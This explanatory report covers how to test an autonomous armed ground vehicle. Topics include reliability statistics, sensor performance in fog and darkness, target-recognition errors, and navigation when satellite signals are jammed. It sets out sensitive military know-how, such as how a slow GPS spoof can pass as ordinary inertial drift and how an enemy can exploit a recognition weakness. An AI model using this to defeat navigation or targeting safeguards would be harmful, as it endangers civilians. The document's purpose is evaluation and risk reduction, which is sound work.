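Testers learn more from each mission if they record a measurement instead of only a pass or a fail. If the vehicle passes every time, testers cannot tell from the passes alone whether smoke matters. Suppose the vehicle must recognise a tank from at least 200 metres away, and does so at 900 metres in clear air, 500 in rain and 250 in smoke. All three are passes, but the distances show that thicker smoke would probably cause a failure.

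Testers can estimate what happens in slightly thicker smoke only if a small change in conditions causes a small change in performance. This is a reasonable assumption for some of the vehicle's functions. A wheel slip of 1 per cent makes the position estimate about 400 metres wrong after 40 km, and 2 per cent makes it about 800 metres wrong, so 1.5 per cent should give about 600. No similar law connects the pixels of an image to a neural network's label, as the stickers on the stop sign showed. Designed experiments will therefore probably save the army more test missions for wheel-based navigation than for target recognition.

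The Department of Defense guidebook recommends testing in stages. Testers first run large, cheap batches of trials on separate components and discard the conditions in which a component obviously fails or easily succeeds. They save the accurate but expensive field tests for the conditions in between. If the field results differ from the batch results, the cause is usually an error in the models used for the batches, so the team corrects the models and repeats the process. This is a sensible way to find a system's limits, but it fills the field tests with hard cases. Testers therefore have to reweight the results to estimate how often the system would fail on ordinary missions.

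### When the acceptable rate is very low

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure bound to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

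The 275 million miles are a lower bound, because even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count of x events is about 1.96 divided by the square root of x. The table gives the miles for this and the other cases.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (human rate: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
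|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the improvement. If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, the distance needed to show a lower death rate would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". A larger fleet would finish in fewer years but would still have to drive the same total distance.

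The benchmark for human driving is also uncertain. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and people do not report every injury or crash. An army that wants to show that the example vehicle makes fewer mistakes than a human crew has a harder problem, because it would first have to measure how often crews attack the wrong target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 at NASA's Langley Research Center. Software doesn't wear out, so a fault is present from the start and causes a failure when a particular input reaches it. Those inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures still look random. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this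 requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Engineers often try to reach such figures by combining components that are individually less reliable. If three separately written programs vote on each output, each is wrong on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

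The same objection applies to a runtime monitor. The Department of Defense guidebook says that certifying an autonomous system requires less evidence if a validated monitor is on board. Suppose the example vehicle chooses a wrong target on 1 mission in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 mistakes. If these failures were independent, a wrong target would get past the monitor on one mission in a million. But a monitor that uses the weapon's faulty position estimate will fail when the weapon does, and testing may not reveal that the failures are linked. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran the system for 100 years would probably not see a joint failure, and might conclude that the programs were independent and the system about a thousand times more reliable than it is.

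Testing is still useful despite these results. One failure in 1,000 missions of 40 minutes is about 1.5 failures per 1,000 hours, a rate that Butler and Finelli classify as low reliability and that an army can test for. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. He also thinks that engineers who could measure reliability but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The army therefore has a good reason to count the example vehicle's failures, even if it will never prove a rate of one in a million.

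### Using evidence from outside the trials

The zero-failure bound is calculated from the trial results alone, without anything testers already knew about the vehicle. Bayesian statistics start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what testers already believe about the failure rate, and update it with the trial results. The prior can be based on component tests, simulation or the record of an earlier version of the vehicle.

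If the testers' prior is worth 240 clean missions, they need only 59 clean live missions to be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Without the prior, they would need 299. But anyone who accepts this prior was already 95 per cent sure, before the first live mission, that the rate was below about 1.2 per cent. Most of the evidence is in the prior, and if the prior came from a simulator that did not model mud, 59 clean missions on gravel would not correct it.

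A prior meant to express ignorance doesn't avoid the problem. After 60 clean missions, two common choices give average failure rates of 1.6 and 0.8 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such conflicts are a reason to use real information, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious upper limits can also mislead in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. If each of the example vehicle's seven functions had passed all 59 of its tests, an analyst who combined the seven 5 per cent limits would report a mission failure rate of 30 per cent, although it is very unlikely that all seven functions are at their limits.

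The Bayesian case is persuasive where the earlier evidence is relevant and open to inspection. In a weapons programme, though, the contractor usually has most of that evidence and also wants to sell the weapon. Testers should at least write down the prior before the live trials and report how the answer changes under a more sceptical one. They should tell the approving officials if the vehicle passes only under the contractor's prior.

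With a reliability growth model, engineers can estimate the failure rate of a system's latest version without a full new set of trials. They test the system, correct each fault they find, and fit a curve to the failure rate as it falls. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such curves for tracking progress and predicting when a system will be good enough, but it warns that most of the models ignore changes in the environment.

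Fitting a curve to a program's falling failure rate doesn't shorten testing enough to show that failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. According to the curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Finding the last fault would still take about 42 years for a slower system that handled one input a minute, with a target of one failure in a billion hours and tests running at 1,000 times normal speed. The method is less certain for neural networks, because retraining doesn't correct one identifiable fault at a time and can create new ones.

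Importance sampling concentrates trials in rare conditions where failure is more likely, then weights the results by how often those conditions occur. Suppose smoke affects 1 per cent of missions. After 59 missions in smoke without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in smoke is below 5 per cent, so smoke adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. With randomly chosen missions, they would need about 5,990 without a failure to show that the overall rate is below 0.05 per cent. Testers still need separate evidence for clear air, and the result depends on how often smoke occurs. If the vehicle moves to a front where smoke affects 30 per cent of missions, the limit on what smoke could add, based on the same 59 trials, rises to 1.5 percentage points. Simulators make more elaborate searches for rare failures practical.

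Testers can also use less severe events as evidence, because these happen more often. In the RAND calculation, 1.6 million miles without a crash are enough to show that a vehicle's crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers, while showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without a death. For the example vehicle, testers could count each time the network labels a civilian vehicle "armoured", even if the monitor stops the attack. A few hundred missions might produce dozens of these events.

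The rate of frequent, minor events may not predict the rate of serious ones. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison in which Google's cars appeared to have fewer crashes that caused only property damage than human drivers, but the researchers could not draw a conclusion about injuries or deaths. A machine may have a different ratio of minor to serious errors from a person. For example, it might almost never scrape a parked car but fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side. Minor events are useful for finding faults and comparing versions, but using them to predict the rate of unintended engagements requires evidence that the two rates rise and fall together.

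### When the enemy chooses the conditions

All these methods assume that trials resemble real use, or that testers know how to correct for the differences. Some differences are easy to miss. If the box contains only tanks, the vehicle cannot attack a tractor by mistake, so a mission without errors there is no evidence that it would spare a tractor. Testers should count only the missions that gave the vehicle a realistic opportunity to make the error.

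The difference is more serious when an enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose the example vehicle works in 80 of the 81 combinations above but always fails in the remaining one, which is dusk, smoke, mud and a tank under a net. If testers choose combinations at random, the average failure rate is 1.2 per cent, and there is a 48 per cent chance that 59 missions will produce no failure. An enemy who discovers the weakness can hide tanks under nets, make smoke and fight at dusk on muddy ground, and the vehicle will then fail on almost every mission.

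Even if the tester calculates it correctly, an overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Fog doesn't become more common because a vehicle performs badly in it, but an enemy will make the worst condition occur as often as possible. The useful figure is then the highest failure rate in any condition the enemy can create, which may be far above the average.

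The assumption that failures are independent is also wrong for vehicles that run the same software. Two hundred such vehicles share the same weaknesses, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others. Failures that would otherwise happen months apart could all come in one morning, before anyone has time to withdraw the fleet.

Testers can partly deal with this by averaging over conditions that the enemy does not control, such as rain, but requiring a separate result for each countermeasure. If ruling out a 5 per cent failure rate against one countermeasure takes 59 missions without a failure, testing against six known countermeasures would take 354.

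To test against unknown countermeasures, testers need an opposing team that is free to search for weaknesses. Such a team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds nothing in four weeks, testers cannot turn that result into a failure rate, because they have not sampled the enemy's future choices. The value of the result depends on the team's skill, its access to the vehicle and the time it had. A real enemy may have months, and may capture a vehicle to experiment on. If it then starts using a new kind of net, none of the testers' earlier missions count as clean trials against that net.

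## Controlled tests of sensing and target recognition in poor visibility

If the example vehicle destroys a tractor during a trial in fog, testers may not be able to tell whether the fog caused the mistake, and they cannot reproduce the same fog to check. They therefore also test sensing on its own, where they can choose a condition, repeat it and change one thing at a time. For example, they spray water at a camera, dim the street lights, or give a recognition network pictures from a place that was not in its training data.

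### How weather and darkness affect each sensor

The example vehicle has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Many military vehicles also have a thermal imager, which forms a picture from the heat objects give off. These sensors respond differently to weather mainly because they use different wavelengths. A particle in the air scatters waves strongly if it is at least about as large as the wavelength, and very little if it is much smaller. A typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. This is about 20 times the wavelength of visible light and about equal to the wavelengths a thermal imager uses, but hundreds of times smaller than the 4 mm wavelength of a car's radar.

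| Sensor | Fog, smoke and dust | Rain and snow | Darkness and glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Contrast falls quickly with distance | Drops blur the lens, and snow hides edges and markings | Dark images are noisy or blurred, and low sun washes out part of the picture |
| Thermal imager | Works through much smoke and thin haze, but not thick fog | Water evens out surface temperatures | Works in the dark, but loses a vehicle as warm as the ground behind it |
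| Lidar | Distant objects disappear, and fog or dust can register as a nearby object | Drops and flakes produce stray points | Works in the dark, though direct sun adds noise |
| Radar | Little effect | Heavy rain weakens echoes, and wet snow can cover the antenna | Little effect |

Engineers describe fog by its visibility V, roughly the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 per cent of its original value. At a distance d, the remaining contrast is about e^(−3d/V). If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres from a camera keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so only about 5 per cent as much light returns from the same object as in clear air. In darkness, a camera needs a longer exposure. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, the example vehicle travels more than half a metre at 60 km/h, enough to blur nearby objects.

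Radar works best in bad weather but gives the least detail. Its beam width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a radar with a 4 mm wavelength and a 10 cm antenna has a beam about 4 metres wide at 100 metres. It can detect a large object in fog, but a tank and a lorry may look much the same. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving in bad weather, likewise describes radar as more robust than cameras or lidar but limited to coarse geometry.

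### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of obstacles in clear air and 55 per cent in fog, and the vehicle does a tenth of its driving in fog. Each sensor then misses 10 per cent overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 1 per cent of the time. Because fog degrades both sensors, the true figure is 3.25 per cent overall and about 30 per cent in fog. Pairing the camera with a radar that missed 10 per cent of obstacles in any weather would reduce the overall figure to 1 per cent.

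Problems other than weather can also affect several sensors at once. Mud from the vehicle's wheels can cover both the camera and the lidar. If the two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, then at 60 km/h the positions they report for the same object are 1.7 metres apart, and the software may treat it as two objects.

Even when sensors are independent, designers have to decide what the vehicle should do if the sensors disagree. If it acts on a report from either of two sensors, missed detections fall but false detections rise. Two sensors that each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of objects would together raise one on about 2 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false detections but increases missed ones. A designer might accept either sensor's report for braking, but requiring both would be safer for firing. A test result therefore applies only to the way the sensors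 were combined in that test.

Many newer systems leave the combining of sensor data to a neural network, which may keep giving weight to a camera that shows only grey. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes one remedy, MSAFusion, which is trained with sensors switched off at random and adjusts each sensor's weight as it runs. *RAF* (2026) also accounts for each sensor's reliability when combining camera, lidar and radar data. Such weighting works only if the software can detect that a sensor has degraded, so testers have to check that as well.

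### Braking tests in rain and darkness

Road-safety organisations have published some of the clearest experiments, using ordinary cars whose driver-assistance systems mostly rely on cameras and radar. For *Rained Out* (2021), the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove cars with automatic braking towards a stopped vehicle on a closed course in simulated moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit it on 17 per cent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33 per cent at 35 mph (56 km/h). In a separate test of lane-keeping systems, cars left their lane 69 per cent of the time. A windscreen dirtied with insects, soil and water made little difference.

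AAA sprayed water onto the windscreen but left the road and tyres dry, so the collisions came from poor sensing, not longer stopping distances. In real rain both problems would occur together. The cars also gave their drivers no alert. An uncrewed vehicle that failed in the same way would continue at full speed.

A year later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published the first night ratings. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) covers 23 models, which approached an adult dummy on dry pavement in light no brighter than a full moon's. The dummy was either crossing the road or at its edge. IIHS ran each test five times and used both high and low beams. Only four models earned the top rating. Twelve earned a basic rating or no credit, although eight of those had done well in daylight. At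 37 mph (60 km/h, the example vehicle's speed), only one model avoided the dummy with both beam settings.

Better headlights did not reliably solve the problem. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes research tests in which the two worst performers on low beam both had good headlights, and a car with poor headlights outperformed all the others. IIHS also calculated three models' night ratings from their daylight results, because their braking systems used only radar. This inference from physics is reasonable for darkness, since radar supplies its own signal, but it would not carry over to heavy rain.

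Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how light and clothing interact. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crossing. They used three levels of street lighting and four outfits: black, white, black with a reflective jacket, and black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The mannequin started from either side of the road, which made 24 combinations on low beam, and they added two on high beam. The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 trials, but their systems performed very differently from one another.

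| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Trials with a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Average reduction in speed | 22% | 41% | 98% |

Street lighting helped the Honda brake for a mannequin in black or white, but the car never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips, with or without lighting. The Mazda slowed for plain black clothing but never for the strips. Clothing designed to make people more visible to drivers made them harder for these systems to detect, possibly because the strips broke up the outline of a body. Adding the separate effects of light and clothing would have predicted the wrong result. The Subaru hit the mannequin once in 53 trials. Even if all the trials were equally difficult, that result would be compatible with a collision rate of up to about 9 per cent.

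Kidd and Spivey suggest that standard test mannequins may encourage carmakers to design for the mannequin. An army that always tests recognition on the same few tank hulks would create the same incentive.

These cars are old by current standards. IIHS (2026) had given 45 models its top award by March 2026, and the award now requires a good rating for pedestrian braking. According to The Brake Report, that rating covers both day and night tests. *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (IIHS, 2026) lists the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 among the later winners. The IIHS tests differ from Kidd and Spivey's experiment, so comparing the results does not measure how much cars have improved since then, but a high collision rate at night is clearly no longer normal for new cars. The rating is still weak evidence for an army vehicle, which may have to drive with its headlights off.

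### Chambers, recordings and altered images

A fog chamber is a closed hall that engineers fill with fog of a chosen density. They can test several sensors on one target in nearly the same fog, and repeat the test after a software change. Most chambers are only tens of metres long, so engineers cannot use them to test whether a vehicle would recognise a tank 900 metres away. The droplets may also differ in size from those in natural fog, which matters most for thermal imagers.

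*ObsDriveBench* names two datasets recorded on real roads in natural weather, RADIATE and K-Radar. But a foggy recording rarely has a matching clear one with the same traffic in the same places, so a lower score in fog may partly reflect a harder scene. Researchers can avoid this by adding artificial fog or snow to clear images and lidar scans, which gives them the same scene with and without the weather. The quality of the comparison then depends on how realistic the artificial weather is. If they add fog to the camera image but leave the lidar scan clear, they test a situation that does not occur in real fog and overstate the benefit of combining the two sensors.

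Modern detectors still lose performance on altered images. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* cites a benchmark by Xie and colleagues in which fog, snow, low light and motion blur sharply reduced the performance of camera-based systems, by amounts that varied between designs. A second study it cites found that dirt, raindrops and fog on the camera caused significant losses, and that lidar and radar helped. Systematic tests of established systems that combine cameras with lidar remain limited. An army therefore cannot assume that a published figure for performance in fog applies to its own vehicle.

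### Recognising vehicles in unfamiliar conditions

Aircraft and satellites can produce more detailed radar images by combining the echoes they collect along their path, as if they carried a much larger antenna. This method, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), works through cloud and at night, but recognizing targets in the images remains difficult. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that a vehicle's radar image depends on its materials, its configuration and the position of its moving parts. Even a small change in viewing angle may alter which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly.

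For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition methods on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now label about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. The ground evidently differed enough between vehicle types to identify them. A network given the whole image scored 99.1 per cent, but that score does not show how much it relied on the ground.

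*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer dataset that shows 40 civilian vehicle types off-centre in the image and in varied surroundings. Shaya trained networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory site, an urban area and woodland.

| What the network received | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
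| Ground only, vehicle removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only, ground removed | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the ground from the images improved performance in new scenes, so the background was misleading the network. SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, got only 16.8 per cent of whole images right in the new scenes. Shaya's single-author study tested few network designs, but the dataset's makers report between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent for comparable networks on the same change of scene. Telling 40 similar types apart is also harder than telling tanks from tractors, so 22.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often a weapon would be right. The fall from 96.8 per cent does show that a high score in familiar surroundings does not guarantee a high score in new ones.

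The depression angle, which measures how steeply the radar points down, mattered almost as much. Shaya varied this angle and kept the amount of training data constant. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Training at more angles helped only when one of them was closer to the test angle, although more angles might help if there were also more data.

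The result for incomplete libraries is more worrying for a weapon. Armed forces usually have many pictures of some vehicles and few of others. In one experiment, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten only at 15. At 60 degrees, it recognised those ten only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at that angle. It misidentified 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the 30 types it had seen at 60 degrees. A rare model of ambulance could similarly be mislabelled as a common armoured vehicle.

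Testers need to separate these causes, and *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) sets out a useful plan for doing so with another radar dataset. In one test, the researchers train on July images at 26 degrees and test at 31, 37 and 45 degrees. In another, they keep the angle the same and change the collection time.

In an experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, the US Air Force tested a recognition program that engineers had trained on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. The program had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor pointed almost straight down. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent. The experiment showed that the program was fragile, but because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles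 all changed at once, it did not show which change was responsible.

Results from drone and satellite images are similar, though less detailed. Project Maven is the US military's main programme for finding objects in such images. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in 2024, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its training data came disproportionately from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, says that in Ukraine the algorithms had difficulty with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. These findings describe earlier versions, and Maven has improved since 2017, but the military has published little that outsiders could use to calculate its current error rates.

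### Why most declared targets can be wrong

Precision falls when civilian vehicles outnumber targets, as the earlier comparison of farmland and town showed, and fog lowers it further. Suppose one object in 1,000 is a target, and the system detects 95 per cent of targets in clear air but only 70 per cent in fog, while the share of other objects that raise a false alarm increases from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

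| Out of 100,000 objects | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 100 |
| Real targets declared | 95 | 70 |
| Other objects declared as targets | 999 | 2,997 |
| Share of declared targets that are real | 8.7% | 2.3% |

If p is the proportion of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of detections that are real targets is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Most of the fall in this share comes from false alarms. If fog reduced detection to 70 per cent with false alarms still at 1 per cent, the share would be 6.5 per cent. If it tripled false alarms with detection still at 95 per cent, the share would be 3.1 per cent. A weather test that counts only missed targets would therefore not measure the more dangerous change, the increase in false alarms.

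For nine in ten declared targets to be real in clear air, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,500. By the rule of three, testers would have to show the system about 28,400 civilian objects without a false alarm to demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence. Taking 28,400 pictures of a few lorries would not be enough. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and a network that mistakes one for a tank will probably mistake the next. Successive video frames are also near-duplicates, so requiring ten frames to agree gives much less protection than it appears to.

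Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its first deployment, in Somalia in 2017. During one raid, however, Maven found a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. One such discovery may justify many false alarms for an analyst who checks each detection, but a weapon that fired on every detection would mostly hit the wrong things.

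A test report should therefore give the error rates for each kind of visibility, which the legal reviewer needs, and the number of distinct objects behind each rate. It should also state the distance at which recognition becomes reliable, because a vehicle that recognises a bus only at 50 metres may already have fired at it from 400 metres. Finally, it should give the share of declared targets that are real, calculated for the actual mix of objects in the area where commanders plan to use the weapon. For a learned system, testers can add Shaya's two simple checks by training and testing it once with only the background and once with only the vehicle.

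### Whether confidence falls when the inputs degrade

A recognition network usually attaches a confidence score to each label, and designers can block the vehicle from firing when the score is too low. This helps only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. The Air Force program that was right about 25 per cent of the time had a confidence of 90 per cent, so a rule that allowed it to act only above 85 per cent would have blocked few of its actions.

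Calibration in one place does not carry over to another. If half the objects in a test set are tanks, 99 per cent of the "tank" labels will be right at the clear-air error rates above, so a score of 99 per cent is accurate. Among the 100,000 objects in the table, with the same network and weather, only 8.7 per cent of "tank" labels are right because tanks are much rarer. Testers therefore have to correct the scores for the proportion of targets the weapon will encounter, or check them on a realistic mix of objects.

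Testers can check whether a network's confidence falls when it should by showing it the same objects in progressively thicker fog, grouping its labels by confidence score, and counting how many in each group are correct. If 91 of 100 labels with scores near 90 per cent are correct in clear air, but only 60 of 100 are correct in thick fog, the scores are no longer a safe basis for firing, even if their average has fallen. Testers should also report how many real targets still score above the firing limit, because a network that scores everything below that limit in light mist would be safe but unable to engage any targets.

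Shaya describes his networks' mistakes on missing vehicles as confident, but his experiments recorded labels and not scores, so they do not show whether a threshold would have caught the errors. He proposes a simpler safeguard for radar. The system has the angle of each image, so it can measure the difference from the closest angle in each candidate's training images and pass the decision to an analyst if the difference is large. If its radio were jammed, the example vehicle would have to break off instead. Surroundings are harder to handle this way than angles, because no single number measures how much a snowy village differs from a desert.

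If fog hides a lorry completely, the network misses it and gives the software no low score to act on. The vehicle therefore needs a separate check on its sensors, such as the farthest distance at which its lidar still gets echoes from the ground. Testers can then measure whether this check gives a warning before or after the vehicle starts to miss obstacles.

### Combined conditions and what happens next

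Most of these experiments vary a few conditions and keep the others easy. AAA's simulated rain left the road dry, and the 2022 night test was on dry pavement, so neither measured how a car brakes on a wet night, when the road reflects headlights. Shaya varied the scene and the angle in separate experiments, but an aircraft over a new country will usually encounter both changes together. A test programme needs some experiments that change one condition, to identify causes, and some that change several, to reveal interactions.

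The braking tests measure the result of the whole sequence from sensing to stopping, while recognition tests end when the network produces a label. Suppose smoke hides a parked lorry from the example vehicle for half a second, while the vehicle travels about 8 metres. The vehicle continues to brake if its software keeps the lorry on its map, but speeds up if the software deletes it. Both versions of the software would get the same detection score. *ObsDriveBench* notes that most work on bad weather deals with detection, and that the decisions that follow remain largely unexplored.

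Errors can also arise in planning, before any sensor is used. In a US Air Force planning experiment covered by Breaking Defense (2025), AI software produced possible courses of action about 400 times as fast as human planners, but not all were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Tests of the sensors themselves in rain and fog could miss this fault.

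## Testing navigation when satellite signals, maps or visibility fail

The enemy jams satellite signals along the example vehicle's route, so the vehicle has to find its position in other ways. Each method fails in different conditions, and some failures give no outward sign. Testers therefore have to measure how large the position error becomes and check whether the vehicle detects when the error is too large.

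### How a vehicle finds its position

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an enemy can jam them by drowning them in noise, and the receiver then usually stops giving a position. In spoofing, the enemy transmits imitation signals, and the receiver computes a false position from them without any warning. TechRadar's *Quantum sensors just survived GPS-denied tests across three military systems* reports about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. 24 Канал's *Дрон "відчуває" Землю*, a Ukrainian news report, explains that a drone that loses its satellite position may keep flying and gradually leave its route.

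An inertial navigation system uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to track every change of speed and direction from a known starting point. An enemy cannot jam it, but its errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position is off by about 2 metres after one minute and more than 170 metres after ten. On longer trips, the system's correction for gravity slows this growth, and engineers usually quote an average drift in nautical miles per hour.

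Visual odometry estimates movement from camera images. The software picks out points such as stones and fence posts in one image, finds them again in the next, and works out how the camera must have moved. Errors in these estimates accumulate. To remove them, the vehicle has to compare what it senses with a map and find the place that matches best.

| Method | What it uses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
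| Satellite navigation | Arrival times of radio signals | Jamming, spoofing, deep valleys |
| Inertial navigation | The vehicle's own acceleration and rotation | Error grows with time |
| Visual odometry | Successive camera images | Darkness, fog, blank snow, drifting dust |
| Terrain matching | Ground heights and an elevation map | Flat ground or water |
| Image matching | A camera image and stored pictures | Night, cloud below an aircraft, and ground that snow, ploughing or shelling has changed |
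| Magnetic matching | The local magnetic field and a map of its variations | Poor maps, or steel in and near the vehicle |

An inertial error grows gradually, whereas a matching error can appear all at once. If the software mistakes one village crossroads for another 3 km away, the estimated position jumps by 3 km and may look more certain than before, because the software has just found a match.

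Most vehicles combine several navigation methods, but a careful enemy can exploit the combination. An inertial system can drift by one nautical mile per hour, or about half a metre per second. If a spoofer moves the false satellite position sideways at 0.4 metres per second, its disagreement with the inertial system looks like ordinary drift. After 40 minutes the false position is 960 metres from the true one. Tests that use only sudden, large jumps in position would miss this attack.

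### How drift becomes a targeting fault

Suppose the example vehicle navigates by inertial sensors alone and drifts by one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour. After 40 minutes, its estimated position is off by about 1.2 km. The box is 2 km wide, so its edge is 1 km from its centre. When the software places the vehicle at the centre, the vehicle may be more than 200 metres outside the box.

The software calculates a target's position by adding the target's measured distance and direction to the vehicle's own position, so the target's position is wrong by the same 1.2 km. As with the compass error described earlier, the vehicle could attack a tank outside the box. Because the inertial system has stayed within its specified drift, the vehicle could still pass separate tests of its navigation and its weapon.

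### The four measures in civil aviation

Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a pilot landing in cloud cannot see that the instruments are wrong. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists four criteria in its manual on satellite navigation. They are still in use. The *Summary of Amendments Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10 Volume I* (2026), from Fiji's aviation authority (CAAF), repeats them when describing a May 2026 change to the international standards.

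| Measure | Meaning | For the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close the estimated position is to the true one | The error is below 100 metres on 95 of 100 missions |
| Integrity | How far users can trust the estimate, including timely warnings when they should not use it | An excessive error triggers a warning before the vehicle fires |
| Continuity | Whether the system keeps working without an unscheduled interruption | Navigation does not drop out between entering the box and attacking |
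| Availability | How often the system provides accuracy with integrity and continuity | The share of missions on which the vehicle arrives with a position good enough for an attack |

Accuracy describes ordinary performance, while integrity deals with rare errors. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, explains that aviation usually states accuracy as the error that 95 per cent of estimates stay within, whereas integrity requirements use figures between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent. A test report that gives only an average position error therefore provides little evidence of integrity.

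An operation's alert limit is the largest error it can tolerate without a warning, and its time to alert is the longest permitted delay before that warning. ICAO's table allows a horizontal error of 7.4 km and a delay of five minutes over the ocean, but only 40 metres and six seconds on a precision approach to a runway. The example vehicle also needs different limits for different tasks. It might drive across open country with an error of 300 metres, provided it can see obstacles, but with the same error it should not fire at a target 200 metres inside the box.

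### The protection level

During a mission, the vehicle cannot measure the error in its position estimate because its true position is unknown. Aircraft systems instead compute a protection level, a bound that the actual error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system raises an alert. Engineers use the term hazardous misleading information for cases where the actual error exceeds the alert limit but the system raises no alert.

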